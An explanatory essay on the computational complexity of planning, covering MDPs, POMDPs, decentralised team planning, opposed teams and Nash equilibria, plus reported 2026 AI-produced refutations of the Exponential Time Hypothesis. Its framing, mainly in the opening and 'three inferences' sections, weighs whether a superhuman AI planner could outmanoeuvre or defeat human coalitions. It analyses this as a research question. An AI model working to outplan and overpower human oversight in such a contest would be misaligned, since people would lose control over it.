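# Do worst-case complexity results limit human coalitions and superhuman planners alike?

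## Why would limits on computation matter in a contest between people and a superhuman planner?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or communication a problem demands as the problem gets larger. Many of its best-known results are limits: for certain kinds of problem, no method is always both right and fast. Mathematicians have proved some of these limits, and others rest on conjectures that most specialists believe. Many planning problems are of this kind. A planner is anything that chooses actions over time to reach a goal, such as a person, an alliance or an AI model. It has to allow for what each action might lead to, facts it cannot see and what others will do, and the possibilities multiply at every step.

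Limits on computation apply to problems, whatever machine or mind is solving them. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay from the venture firm Pebblebed, emphasizes that complexity theory classifies a problem by every possible way of solving it, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Its theorems therefore cover a superhuman AI on conventional hardware as much as a general staff with a room full of computers. This is why people are tempted to apply the theory to the question of whether a human coalition, meaning several parties with partly different interests who act together towards a shared aim, could hold its own against an AI that plans better than any person. They draw at least three conclusions from it, which support different answers and take some vocabulary to state properly.

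### Problems, instances and growth

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question, such as "What is the shortest round trip through a given set of towns?" An instance is one case of it, such as the same question about fifteen particular towns in Bavaria. The theory measures hardness by how the work grows with the size of the instance, usually written n. A single instance is never hard in this sense, because a program could always have that one answer stored inside it.

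Suppose one algorithm needs n² steps and another needs 2ⁿ. *Complexity*, an online introduction to the subject, sets the two side by side:

| n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 900 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 1,099,511,627,776 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,125,899,906,842,624 |

At one step per second, the first algorithm finishes the n = 50 case in about 42 minutes, while the second takes roughly 36 million years. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps grows like n raised to a fixed power, such as n² or n³, and exponential if n is in the exponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains the convention that a problem counts as feasible if some algorithm solves it in a polynomial number of steps. The convention is crude, because even a problem that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would count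 as feasible, but it separates the two right-hand columns of the table well enough.

Instances of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty, so describing a problem by a single growth rate requires a rule for which instance to count. The classical rule is to count the worst one, which Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) describe in *Computational foundations of the human world* as letting an adversary choose the input. A problem is hard in the worst case if every algorithm that is right on all instances takes very long on at least some of them. Typical-case hardness is a separate question about how common those instances are and whether anybody meets them in practice.

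### Classes of problems

Complexity theorists turn each problem into a yes/no question before sorting it into a class. For a planning problem, they set a threshold and ask whether any plan reaches it, rather than asking for the best plan. Finding the best plan is at least as hard as answering that question, because anyone who had the best plan could answer it by comparing the plan with the threshold.

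Four complexity classes matter for planning, and a relief organisation with trucks in a flooded district can illustrate all of them. Deciding whether there is a route from the depot to a certain village shorter than 40 kilometres is in P, because shortest paths can be found in polynomial time. Deciding whether one truck can visit every village and return on a limited tank of fuel is in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Anyone can quickly check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but every known method of finding such a route takes exponential time in the worst case.

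In the next case, a single dispatcher directs the truck for many days, while roads flood at random and reports of which are open are patchy. The problem is to decide whether the dispatcher can deliver at least 50 tonnes on average. A computer can work through the tree of possible reports one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each. This may take exponential time but needs only a polynomial amount of memory, which places the problem in the class PSPACE. In the last case, there are two trucks with no radio contact, and each driver sees different roads. A full plan now consists of two sets of instructions that must fit together, and each set may be exponentially long. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems whose proposed solutions may be that long and may take exponential time to check.

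The classes P, NP, PSPACE, EXP (the problems solvable in exponential time) and NEXP are nested, each contained in the next. P sits inside PSPACE because a computation that runs for polynomially many steps can touch only polynomially many memory cells. It is much harder to establish whether neighbouring classes differ. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP, and so from NEXP, but P versus NP remains open. In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. Under ETH, 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about logical formulas, needs exponential time in the worst case. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that the conjecture's two originators were helping to organise an independent review. Even if the proofs are correct, they leave P versus NP open, because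 an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be slower than any polynomial.

Theorists compare two problems using a reduction, a procedure that converts any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same yes/no answer. For example, the road question is whether a truck can visit each of n villages exactly once and return to its start using only roads that survived the flood. To reduce this to the fuel question, we set the distance between two villages to 1 if a surviving road joins them and 2 otherwise, then ask whether a round trip of total length n exists. Only a trip that keeps to surviving roads can be that short. A fast algorithm for the fuel question would therefore give a fast algorithm for the road question, so the fuel question must be at least as hard. Reducing A to B shows that B is hard if A is, not the reverse.

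Bernstein, Givan and colleagues define hardness and completeness in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, which for classes above P means in polynomial time. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Hardness sets only a lower bound on difficulty, so an NP-hard problem may be far harder than anything in NP, whereas completeness also sets a matching upper bound. The round trip on limited fuel is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

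### Three models of planning

The truck stories are too informal for theorems, which need exact definitions. The simplest standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the world is always in one of a finite set of states. At each step, the planner sees the state and picks an action, the world moves at random to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the planner collects a reward. The process runs for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and the planner tries to maximize the expected total reward.

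*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes a puzzle that shows what changes when the planner cannot see everything. A hungry tiger is behind one of two closed doors, and treasure is behind the other. If the doors were glass, this would be a trivial MDP. Behind solid doors, the planner can only listen, for a small penalty, and it sometimes mishears. It has to act on the history of what it has heard, a problem modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

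In a two-person version of the problem, two people stand in front of the doors and cannot tell each other what they hear. At each step, each can listen or open a door. If either opens the treasure door, both share the reward. If either opens the tiger's door, both are penalised, but less if they open it together. Each must consider where the tiger is, what the other has probably heard and what the other will probably do. This is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which the members of a team share one goal but each see and remember different things. Only the seeing and acting are decentralised, so one author may write all the instructions in advance with full knowledge of the model.

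An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a horizon T, a probability Pr(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. A POMDP adds a set Ω of possible observations and a table O(s, a, s′, o) of the probability of observing o after that step. A Dec-POMDP adds a set I of team members, gives each member i its own actions Aᵢ and observations Ωᵢ, and makes Pr, R and O depend on the members' combined actions. In the yes/no version of each model, the question is whether any policy has an expected total reward of at least K.

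| Model | Tuple | A policy assigns an action to | Yes/no version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | ⟨S, A, Pr, R, T⟩ | each state at each step | P-complete |
| POMDP | ⟨S, A, Pr, R, Ω, O, T⟩ | each history of observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, Pr, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, T⟩ | each member's own history, with one policy per member | NEXP-complete, even for two members |

These classifications assume a horizon shorter than the number of states, a condition that Bernstein and colleagues include in their definitions. The third column shows where the exponential comes from. A listener who can hear one of two sounds in each round needs an instruction for every possible sequence of sounds. For 30 rounds of action, one team member needs instructions for 2³⁰ − 1 histories, a little over a billion, even in a world with only two doors. A joint policy consists of one such table of instructions for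 each member.

In a Dec-POMDP, all members also share a single reward, unlike the members of a real coalition. When members have private rewards, the corresponding model is a partially observable stochastic game, which Seuken and Zilberstein distinguish from the cooperative models for that reason.

### Three inferences from the same theorems

The most reassuring conclusion is that intractability stops a superhuman planner from outmanoeuvring large numbers of people. Pebblebed nearly says this, arguing that any superintelligence faces hard problems just as we do, and that people could also put such problems in its way on purpose, as cryptographers do when they make an attacker solve a hard problem to read a message. *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out a broader argument of this kind before disputing it. Its premises are that most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes,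 and that hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes, so even the best agent solves instances only slightly larger than its rivals do. Slightly larger solutions are also supposed to earn only slightly larger rewards, and these gains are supposed to stay slight over the long run, even when added up over many AIs.

Limits on computation protect people in a contest with a superhuman planner only if two further conditions hold. First, winning must require the planner to solve the hard problem, or come very close, on the instances that come up. If a merely good plan is enough to win, the theorem gives people no protection. Second, the people's own task must be easy, so that keeping their position doesn't depend on solving an equally hard problem.

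The second inference is that a large coalition cannot coordinate against a single capable opponent, because a coalition is a team with scattered information and planning for such teams is the hardest case in the table above. Hamilton and colleagues supply a premise for this inference, although they write about human societies and not AI. They argue that growing populations face coordination problems that are fundamentally harder to solve, with conflicts of interest that can lead to combinatorial blow-up. They also write that a group is unlikely to converge on an equilibrium, a stable outcome that game theorists expect self-interested parties to settle into, if no algorithm can find it in reasonable time.

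This supports a conclusion about a contest only if three conditions hold. First, the coalition's members must be unable to pool what they know, because a team that shared every observation instantly and freely would amount to one planner, and the POMDP would describe it. Second, their task must require the best joint policy, or something near it, so that a rough division of labour would fail. Third, the AI must count as one planner. If it acts through many instances of the same model, each with its own context, it may be more like the team in the third row than the lone dispatcher in the second, which would put the supposed asymmetry in doubt.

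Even if the same limits on computation apply to people and machines, one side could still have an advantage. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who writes that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains as well as electronic computers. Both would then have to rely on heuristics for some problems. A heuristic is a method that often works well without any proof that it comes close to the best answer. Aaronson observes that robots would need only better imperfect heuristics than ours to defeat humanity.

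In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman expect an AI that makes its own long-term plans to have no significant advantage over humans helped by AI tools with short-term goals. They reason that large social systems are chaotic, so beyond some horizon even a very able forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb. This argument is about prediction and does not depend on whether P equals NP.

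The third inference, from a shared limit to a level contest, needs two assumptions if it is drawn from complexity theory alone. The first is that both sides face problems of the same class and similar size, which may be false if attacking is easier than defending, or the reverse. The second is that faster hardware, more memory and better heuristics don't let one side solve instances so much larger that the difference decides the outcome. The classes in the table can't support the second assumption, because they describe how work grows with n, not how fast any particular planner does it.

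## What has been proved about planning in teams and against rivals?

Each result applies to one precisely stated problem, and a small change in the statement can move the problem up or down by several complexity classes. The length of the horizon and what a policy may depend on matter most. In the table, an instance's size is the number of symbols needed to write out all its probabilities and rewards.

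| Who plans | What each action may depend on | Horizon | Complete for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner (MDP) | the current state and step | polynomial in the instance's size | P |
| One planner or a cooperating team | only the latest observation | the instance's size | NP |
| One planner (POMDP) | the planner's whole history of observations | below the number of states | PSPACE |
| One planner (MDP) | the current state and step | any number, written in binary | EXP |
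| A team of two or more with one shared reward (Dec-POMDP) | each member's own history | below the number of states | NEXP |
| Two opposed teams of equal size, with at least two members each | each member's own history | the instance's size | NEXP with an NP oracle |

### One planner

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the P and PSPACE results. An MDP with a short horizon is easy because the planner can work backwards. With one step left, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. With two steps left, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the state it leads to, and so on back to the start. If vₙ(s) is the most the planner can expect from state s with n steps left, and v₀(s) = 0, then

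vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pr(s, a, s′) · vₙ₋₁(s′) ],

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. With 100 states and 10 actions, each step back takes about 100,000 multiplications, so a horizon of 99 takes fewer than 10 million.

This method, called value iteration, makes one pass for every step of the horizon, so the horizon needs a bound. A horizon of a billion takes only 30 binary digits to write, but value iteration then needs a billion passes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noted that exponential time is enough in this case and left open whether a planner could do better. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues answered this in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) by proving the problem EXP-complete. Value iteration can also need exponential memory, because it keeps only one number per state at a time but those numbers can grow to exponentially many digits. So even for a planner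 who sees everything, the problem is easy only over a moderate number of steps.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, for some POMDPs, a planner most likely can't follow an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while it acts, no matter how much computation it does in advance. This is relevant to AI models because developers use enormous amounts of computation to train them before they act. The result applies only to optimal policies.

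Much of the difficulty comes from having to react to a long history. A planner with no observations has an NP-complete problem, since its policy is just a list of actions, one per step. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, consider policies that react only to the latest observation. The problem is then NP-complete for both a single planner and a cooperating team, so the gap between individuals and teams disappears. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) catalogues many such variants. They range in complexity from nondeterministic logarithmic space, where highly parallel algorithms exist, to exponential space, depending on the type of policy and how the process is written down.

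The infinite-horizon POMDP problem is undecidable under several standard criteria, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly on every instance, however long it runs. Bernstein and colleagues note that the same holds for teams, because a POMDP is a special case of a Dec-POMDP.

### Two agents, two actions, two signals

A small example shows how a team's problem differs from a lone planner's. Two team members each act three times, choosing between two actions each time, and hear one of two signals after each step. Neither learns what the other heard. A member's policy specifies an action for the start, for each of the 2 possible first signals, and for each of the 4 possible sequences of two signals. That makes 7 choices between 2 actions, so each member has 2⁷ = 128 policies and the team has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 joint policies.

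Now suppose one planner hears both streams of signals and picks both actions. There are 4 possible pairs of signals after each step, so the planner's policy needs 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 entries. Each entry has 4 options, one for each pair of actions, which gives 4²¹ policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives a general formula for the number of joint policies a team has. For m members, each with A actions and O observations, and a horizon of T, the number is A raised to the power m(Oᵀ − 1)/(O − 1). The exponent grows exponentially with T, so the number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially.

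| Horizon | Joint policies of the team | Policies of one planner who hears both streams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2² | 2² |
| 2 | 2⁶ | 2¹⁰ |
| 3 | 2¹⁴ | 2⁴² |
| 4 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁷⁰ |
| 5 | 2⁶² | 2⁶⁸² |

The single planner can imitate any joint policy of the team by ignoring some of what it hears, so it always does at least as well. Its problem is also easier, even though it has many more policies, because it can work backwards through the tree of everything it might do and hear. At horizon 3, this tree has 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 decision points, because each point leads to 16 others, one for each combination of a pair of actions and a pair of signals. The planner compares four options at each point, and its choice after one history never restricts its choice after another.

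The team can't split its problem up like this. At the last step, the members' histories can combine in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, but the joint policy has only 4 + 4 = 8 instructions. Each instruction for one member has to work for all four histories the other may have had. The best action depends on what the other member will do in each case, and the other member's best actions depend in turn on the first member's instructions.

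For the same reason, improving instructions one at a time can get stuck. Suppose two truck drivers without a radio can go north, where a 10-tonne load needs both trucks, or south, where each truck can carry 2 tonnes alone. If both have instructions to go south, they deliver 4 tonnes. Redirecting one of them cuts this to 2 tonnes, while redirecting both raises it to 10. The solution is easy to find here because there are only four pairs of instructions to compare. When each driver has a billion instructions, a useful change may involve many of them at once.

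A computer can check all 16,384 joint policies of the small team in an instant. At horizon 5 the team has 2⁶² joint policies, and checking a billion per second would take about 146 years. But having many policies doesn't prove that a problem is hard, as the planner with 4.4 trillion of them shows. There could be a way to skip nearly all of the team's policies too.

### The tiling reduction

Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can always plan correctly for a team of two. They reduced tiling, a known NEXP-complete problem, to this planning problem. A tiling instance gives the side length n of a square board, a list of tile types, and two lists of permitted neighbours, one for tiles side by side and one for tiles one above the other. A particular type must go in the corner square (0, 0). The problem is to decide whether some arrangement of tiles fills the board and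 follows these rules.

The instance gives n in binary, so one extra digit doubles the side of the board. A number with 51 binary digits can describe a board with 2⁵⁰ squares on a side and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) in total. A complete tiling is therefore exponentially longer than the instance.

The reduction works like a detective who questions two witnesses in separate rooms. From any tiling instance, it builds a game for two agents with one shared reward, in which the best they can do is lose nothing. They can achieve an expected reward of zero if and only if the board has a valid tiling. The game has five phases:

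1. **Select.** A random draw picks one bit of each agent's future address and fixes its value. The game stores only these two bits. Each agent can see the bit stored for the other, but not which of its own bits is stored.
2. **Generate.** Each agent receives the address of a random square, bit by bit. The game forgets every bit except the stored ones.
3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile type for its square.
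4. **Echo.** Each agent repeats its address, bit by bit. A small automaton compares the two streams and works out whether the squares are identical, side by side, one above the other, or unrelated. An agent that gets its stored bit wrong costs the team a point.
5. **Test.** If the squares are identical, the tile types must be too. If they are neighbours, the pair must be on the relevant list. If both are (0, 0), both agents must have named the required type. Any violation costs a point.

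The reduction needs the echo phase to keep the game small. A separate state for every pair of squares would take 2²⁰⁰ states for the board above, so the game can't store the addresses and the agents have to repeat them. They can't safely lie, because any false bit might be the one the game stored, and even a small chance of losing a point makes the expected reward negative. The echo has to come after the query, because otherwise the agents could learn from the automaton how their squares are related and choose their tiles to suit.

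If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on one in advance, answer from it, echo honestly and never lose a point. The other half of the proof shows that this is the only way to never lose a point. Each agent must allow for the other being on the same square, so both must assign it the same tile. Each must also allow for the other being on an adjacent square, so neighbouring tiles must fit. Their answers therefore form a single valid tiling of the whole board.

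The stored bits complicate this slightly, because an agent may learn from the other's bit that they are on different squares. The proof therefore uses only cases in which the visible bit matches the agent's own address. There are enough such cases to test every rule, because neighbouring squares always share some bits (two squares in the same row share all the bits of the row number).

Allen (2015) points out in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that separating the agents is essential. For example, a 4 × 4 board might have red and blue tiles, with red required in the corner. Tiles one above the other must match, and the only permitted side-by-side pair is red on the left and blue on the right. No valid tiling exists, because nothing can go to the right of a blue tile. An agent who knew both squares being tested could still pass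 every test by answering "red, blue" for squares side by side and "red, red" for all others. Two separated agents can't do this, because the one asked about the second square of a row would have to answer blue in case the other was asked about the first square, and red in case the other was asked about the third.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk later removed the need for the echo. Their game branches at random at the start. One branch gives both agents the same address, the others give them neighbouring addresses, and the agents never find out which branch they are in. Consecutive binary numbers agree up to some digit, where the smaller number has a 0 and the larger a 1. After that digit, the smaller has only 1s and the larger only 0s. A branch can therefore give the agents neighbouring addresses digit by digit without storing either address.

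To show that the problem is NEXP-complete, Bernstein and colleagues also needed an upper bound. If the horizon is below the number of states, a joint policy is at most exponentially long, so a nondeterministic machine can guess one in exponential time. It can then use the fixed policy to convert the game into an exponentially large MDP and calculate the expected reward. Only this half of the proof needs the bound on the horizon. The hardness half works even with very short games. The tiling game on an n × n board takes 4 log₂ n + 4 steps, which is 204 for the board with 2¹⁰⁰ squares.

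The two agents have identical goals, trust each other completely and can spend unlimited time agreeing on a joint policy beforehand. The problem would still be NEXP-hard if a single author wrote both policies. A coalition whose members bargain, free-ride or distrust each other faces those difficulties as well as the computational one.

The theorem also holds if the two agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state. If the agents could pool their observations at every step, their problem would be an ordinary MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time over such horizons. The entire increase in complexity from P to NEXP therefore comes from the agents having to act separately on private information. How much communication would remove this difficulty is an important question for AI systems made of many copies.

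However, the threshold in this reduction is very strict. Any particular ordered pair of squares comes up with probability 1/n⁴. On a board with 1,024 squares on a side, a single fault in the tiling would lower honest agents' average score by about one trillionth of a point, and they would still miss the threshold. The proof therefore shows that finding the best joint policy is hard, but it does not by itself show that finding an excellent but suboptimal one is hard.

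### Two teams

A team with a rival needs a joint policy that works whatever the rival does. Goldsmith and Mundhenk study this problem in partially observable stochastic games, where each player has a private reward. They divide the players into two teams of k members each and let the game run for as many steps as the instance has bits. They ask whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, no matter which policies the second team chooses. For every k of at least 2, this problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle.

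An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. Here, the oracle answers NP questions, which can be exponentially long, for a machine that can already guess and check exponentially long solutions.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that this is enough by having the machine guess policies for the first team and build a much larger game with those policies written into its rules. Each state of the larger game records the full history so far, so the second team needs no memory. The machine then queries the oracle to find out whether the second team has any reply that leaves a member of the first team without a positive reward.

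The hardness proof uses a tiling problem with two boards. The problem is to decide whether some valid tiling has a last row that can't be the first row of any valid tiling. The first team has to know a valid tiling of its own board, which earns it 1 point. The second team tries to continue from that tiling's last row. If it succeeds, the first team loses the point and ends with zero. If no continuation exists, the first team's expected total stays above zero whatever the second team does.

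Nobody has proved that competition makes the problem strictly harder than cooperation, despite the paper's title. If P equalled NP, the machine could compute the oracle's answers itself in exponential time, and the two classes would be the same.

The proof requires at least two members on each side, since a lone player would see every square its side had to tile and could cheat. It therefore doesn't cover the case that matters most here, a coalition against one opponent. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's upper bound still applies to that case, and a lower bound follows from the team result. If the opponent is powerless, the coalition is a team, so planning for a coalition against one opponent is NEXP-hard. Similarly, a lone planner facing powerless opponents has a POMDP, so planning for one against many is PSPACE-hard.

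These lower bounds seem to make the lone planner's problem easier than a team's, but the difference may only reflect what has been proved so far. In 2015, Allen listed the exact complexity of planning alone against one rival, and against many, as open. He conjectured from preliminary results that both problems are NEXP-complete when all players share the same observations. If he is right, planning alone against a capable rival can be as hard as planning for a team, even when no player has private information.

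Allen's own theorem is for a milder form of competition, which he calls self-preserving. The problem is to decide whether the first team has policies that earn it a positive reward against at least one reply, and against every reply that also earns the second team a positive reward. The first team doesn't have to guard against opponents who would give up a positive reward to hurt it. This problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle whatever the size of the teams, including one against one. Allen's proof doesn't need a second member on each side because it checks the two rivals' answers against each other. Whether the theorem applies depends on the opponent's motives, so it fits commercial rivals better than an enemy prepared to accept any loss.

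All of these questions concern plans that must hold up against every possible reply. Finding a best response, the plan that does best against an opponent's fixed and known plan, can be much easier. If the opponent's plan is short enough to write into the model, a lone planner can find a best response by solving an ordinary POMDP. A side that has to commit to its plan openly may therefore leave its rival with the easier problem.

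### Equilibria

When coalition members' interests partly conflict, the standard equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, which consists of one strategy for each player, chosen so that no player can gain by switching alone. A strategy may involve chance, such as playing one option a third of the time. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium.

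Because of this guarantee, NP-completeness is the wrong notion for the problem. As Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), NP consists of yes/no questions, and the answer to "Does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. The difficult part is finding one, and the matching class for that task is PPAD, which contains search problems whose solutions must exist for a particular combinatorial reason.

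The standard example is a network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one way in and one way out. If a street begins at one junction, some street must begin or end at another. A short program can list the neighbours of any junction, but there may be exponentially many junctions, so following the street to its end could take exponential time.

*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) describes how theorists proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved it for four-player games, allowing exponentially small errors because exact equilibria may involve irrational numbers. Two separate teams soon extended the result to three players. Chen and Deng then proved it for two-player games, which had seemed as if they might be easier because their equilibria are simpler. Each proof constructs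 a game in which any equilibrium encodes a step-by-step simulation of the program that describes the street network.

According to Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the result for two players with n options each also covers approximate equilibria, in which a player could still gain a little by switching, as long as the permitted gain shrinks like one over a polynomial in n. If one player's gain always equals the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, so the result does not cover pure conflict. The two-player problem is hard because the players' interests can be partly shared and partly opposed, as in a coalition.

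PPAD-completeness is a weaker kind of hardness than the results for teams establish. Anyone can check a proposed equilibrium of a two-player game quickly, so if P equalled NP, finding one would be easy too. But the theorem applies to games already written out as a table, with a row or column for every strategy. In the example with two actions and two signals, that table is 128 by 128 at horizon 3. At horizon 5 it has over two billion rows and as many columns, so for planning over time, even writing down the game takes exponential work.

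## Which of these limits are proved, and which rest on conjectures that could fall?

Mathematicians have proved all the completeness results for planning, but completeness only means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. To conclude that the problem has no fast algorithm, we also have to know that some problem in the class has none. Mathematicians have known this about EXP and NEXP since the 1960s and 1970s, but they only assume it about NP, PSPACE and PPAD.

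### Limits that need no conjecture

The proofs for the large classes come from the time hierarchy theorems, which establish that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Let D be a program that takes the text of any other program, of length n, as its input. D runs that program on that same text for up to 2ⁿ steps and outputs the opposite answer, or "yes" if the program hasn't answered by then. D needs somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps, so the problem it solves is in EXP.

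Suppose a program Q always gave the same answers as D in polynomial time. We can pad Q's text with meaningless comments until 2ⁿ exceeds the time Q needs for a text of that length. Given this padded text, D runs Q to the end and outputs the opposite of Q's answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. So no polynomial-time program can do what D does.

Every problem in EXP, including D's, reduces efficiently to any EXP-complete or NEXP-complete problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for planning in a team would therefore solve D's problem in polynomial time, which is impossible. This holds even if P equals NP.

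| Planning problem | Complete for | It has no polynomial-time algorithm if |
|---|---|---|
| Team with one shared reward (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP | (proved) |
| Two opposed teams | NEXP with an NP oracle | (proved) |
| One planner who sees everything, horizon written in binary | EXP | (proved) |
| One planner with partial sight (POMDP), short horizon | PSPACE | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Policies that react only to the latest observation | NP | P ≠ NP |
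| Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game | PPAD | some PPAD problem has no polynomial-time algorithm |

The undecidability of infinite-horizon POMDPs is also proved without any conjecture. Each of the last two assumptions in the table implies the one above it, but nobody has proved the converse. The hardness of finding equilibria is therefore the easiest of the three to overturn, and the hardness of POMDPs is the most secure.

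In a contest between a coalition and a lone AI, most of the proved limits apply to the coalition. Planning for a coalition against one opponent is NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. The hardness of a lone planner's problem over a short horizon is only conjectured. If P equalled PSPACE, that problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the coalition's still would not. Hardly any specialist expects P to equal PSPACE, so this difference reflects what mathematicians have managed to prove more than who would win.

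The proved limits cover only deterministic algorithms. Nobody has ruled out that a randomized algorithm could solve every NEXP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error, although almost all specialists doubt it. Comparing every joint policy of a team takes doubly exponential time, but the time hierarchy argument shows only that some instances of size n need at least 2 to the power of nᵟ steps, for some constant δ > 0. Whether planning for a team takes more than exponential time depends on whether EXP differs from NEXP, which is also open.

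### The claims against the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-complete problem might have an algorithm that takes far fewer than exponentially many steps, such as n^(log n), so theorists who want sharper bounds usually assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true/false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method whose running time grows like 1.618ⁿ, or 2^(0.69n). Under the ETH, no algorithm can reduce the 0.69 below some positive constant.

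The two companies set out their claims in OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false* and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as 2 raised to a constant multiple of

n · log log n / √(log n).

The factor multiplying n tends to zero, as a refutation requires, but very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1, the factor would be 1 at 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every assignment, and would still be 1/2 at 2²⁵⁶ variables. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

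Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains why Anthropic's method gains so slowly. The algorithm converts the count into one large sum over a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. It rewrites the requirement that linked nodes agree on their string as a sum of positive and negative terms that take less computation to evaluate. It then merges nodes into groups and repeats the procedure on the merged network. Each extra level of recursion squares the number of nodes but reduces the exponent only by a constant factor.

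Majdoddin also calculates how large a formula must be before the proved bound beats the best older algorithms. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, Anthropic's original bound is better above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Majdoddin's improvements lower this threshold to about 2⁴²⁰, which still exceeds the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate falls from 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. OpenAI's main algorithm tries every assignment for formulas with up to about 2 to the power of 11 billion variables.

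These figures come from a preprint that its single author wrote with Anthropic's Claude models, but he reports that Tulsyan and Szeider independently obtained values that match his model. The figures leave out lower-order terms, so the true thresholds are, if anything, higher.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI dates its proof to 16 October and its check in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to the next day. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic announced its result a few hours after OpenAI and also dated its proof to 16 October. Anthropic also published a Lean version. According to Root.cz, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but still strong enough to refute the ETH. A Lean check leaves little room for a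 gap in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the ETH, are examining the claimed refutation with Ryan Williams of MIT. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they stressed in an open letter that their participation does not certify the result. It also reports Williams's statement that they had signed no confidentiality agreement and would not be paid. The University of California San Diego described the examination on 19 November. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still presented the refutation as a claim and reported no verdict from the group.

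Other researchers haven't waited for the reviewers' verdict. Brunner and colleagues state outright that the ETH is false, while the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls the two results "candidate refutations". Shiva Kintali has posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof, and on 25 November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass offered another argument against the hypothesis. The ETH is probably false, given the two different algorithms and machine-checked proofs, but the reviewers have not yet confirmed this.

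### What would fall with it

Very little of the theory of planning depends on the ETH. The completeness results don't assume it, and both companies' algorithms are compatible with P ≠ NP. Even for the tiling problem used to prove that planning for teams is hard, the speed-up would be modest. A board with 2¹⁰⁰ squares becomes a formula with at least 2¹⁰⁰ variables. If the hidden constant were 1, the algorithms would cut the exponent from roughly 2¹⁰⁰ to about two thirds of that. With the actual constants, the board is far too small for the algorithms to help.

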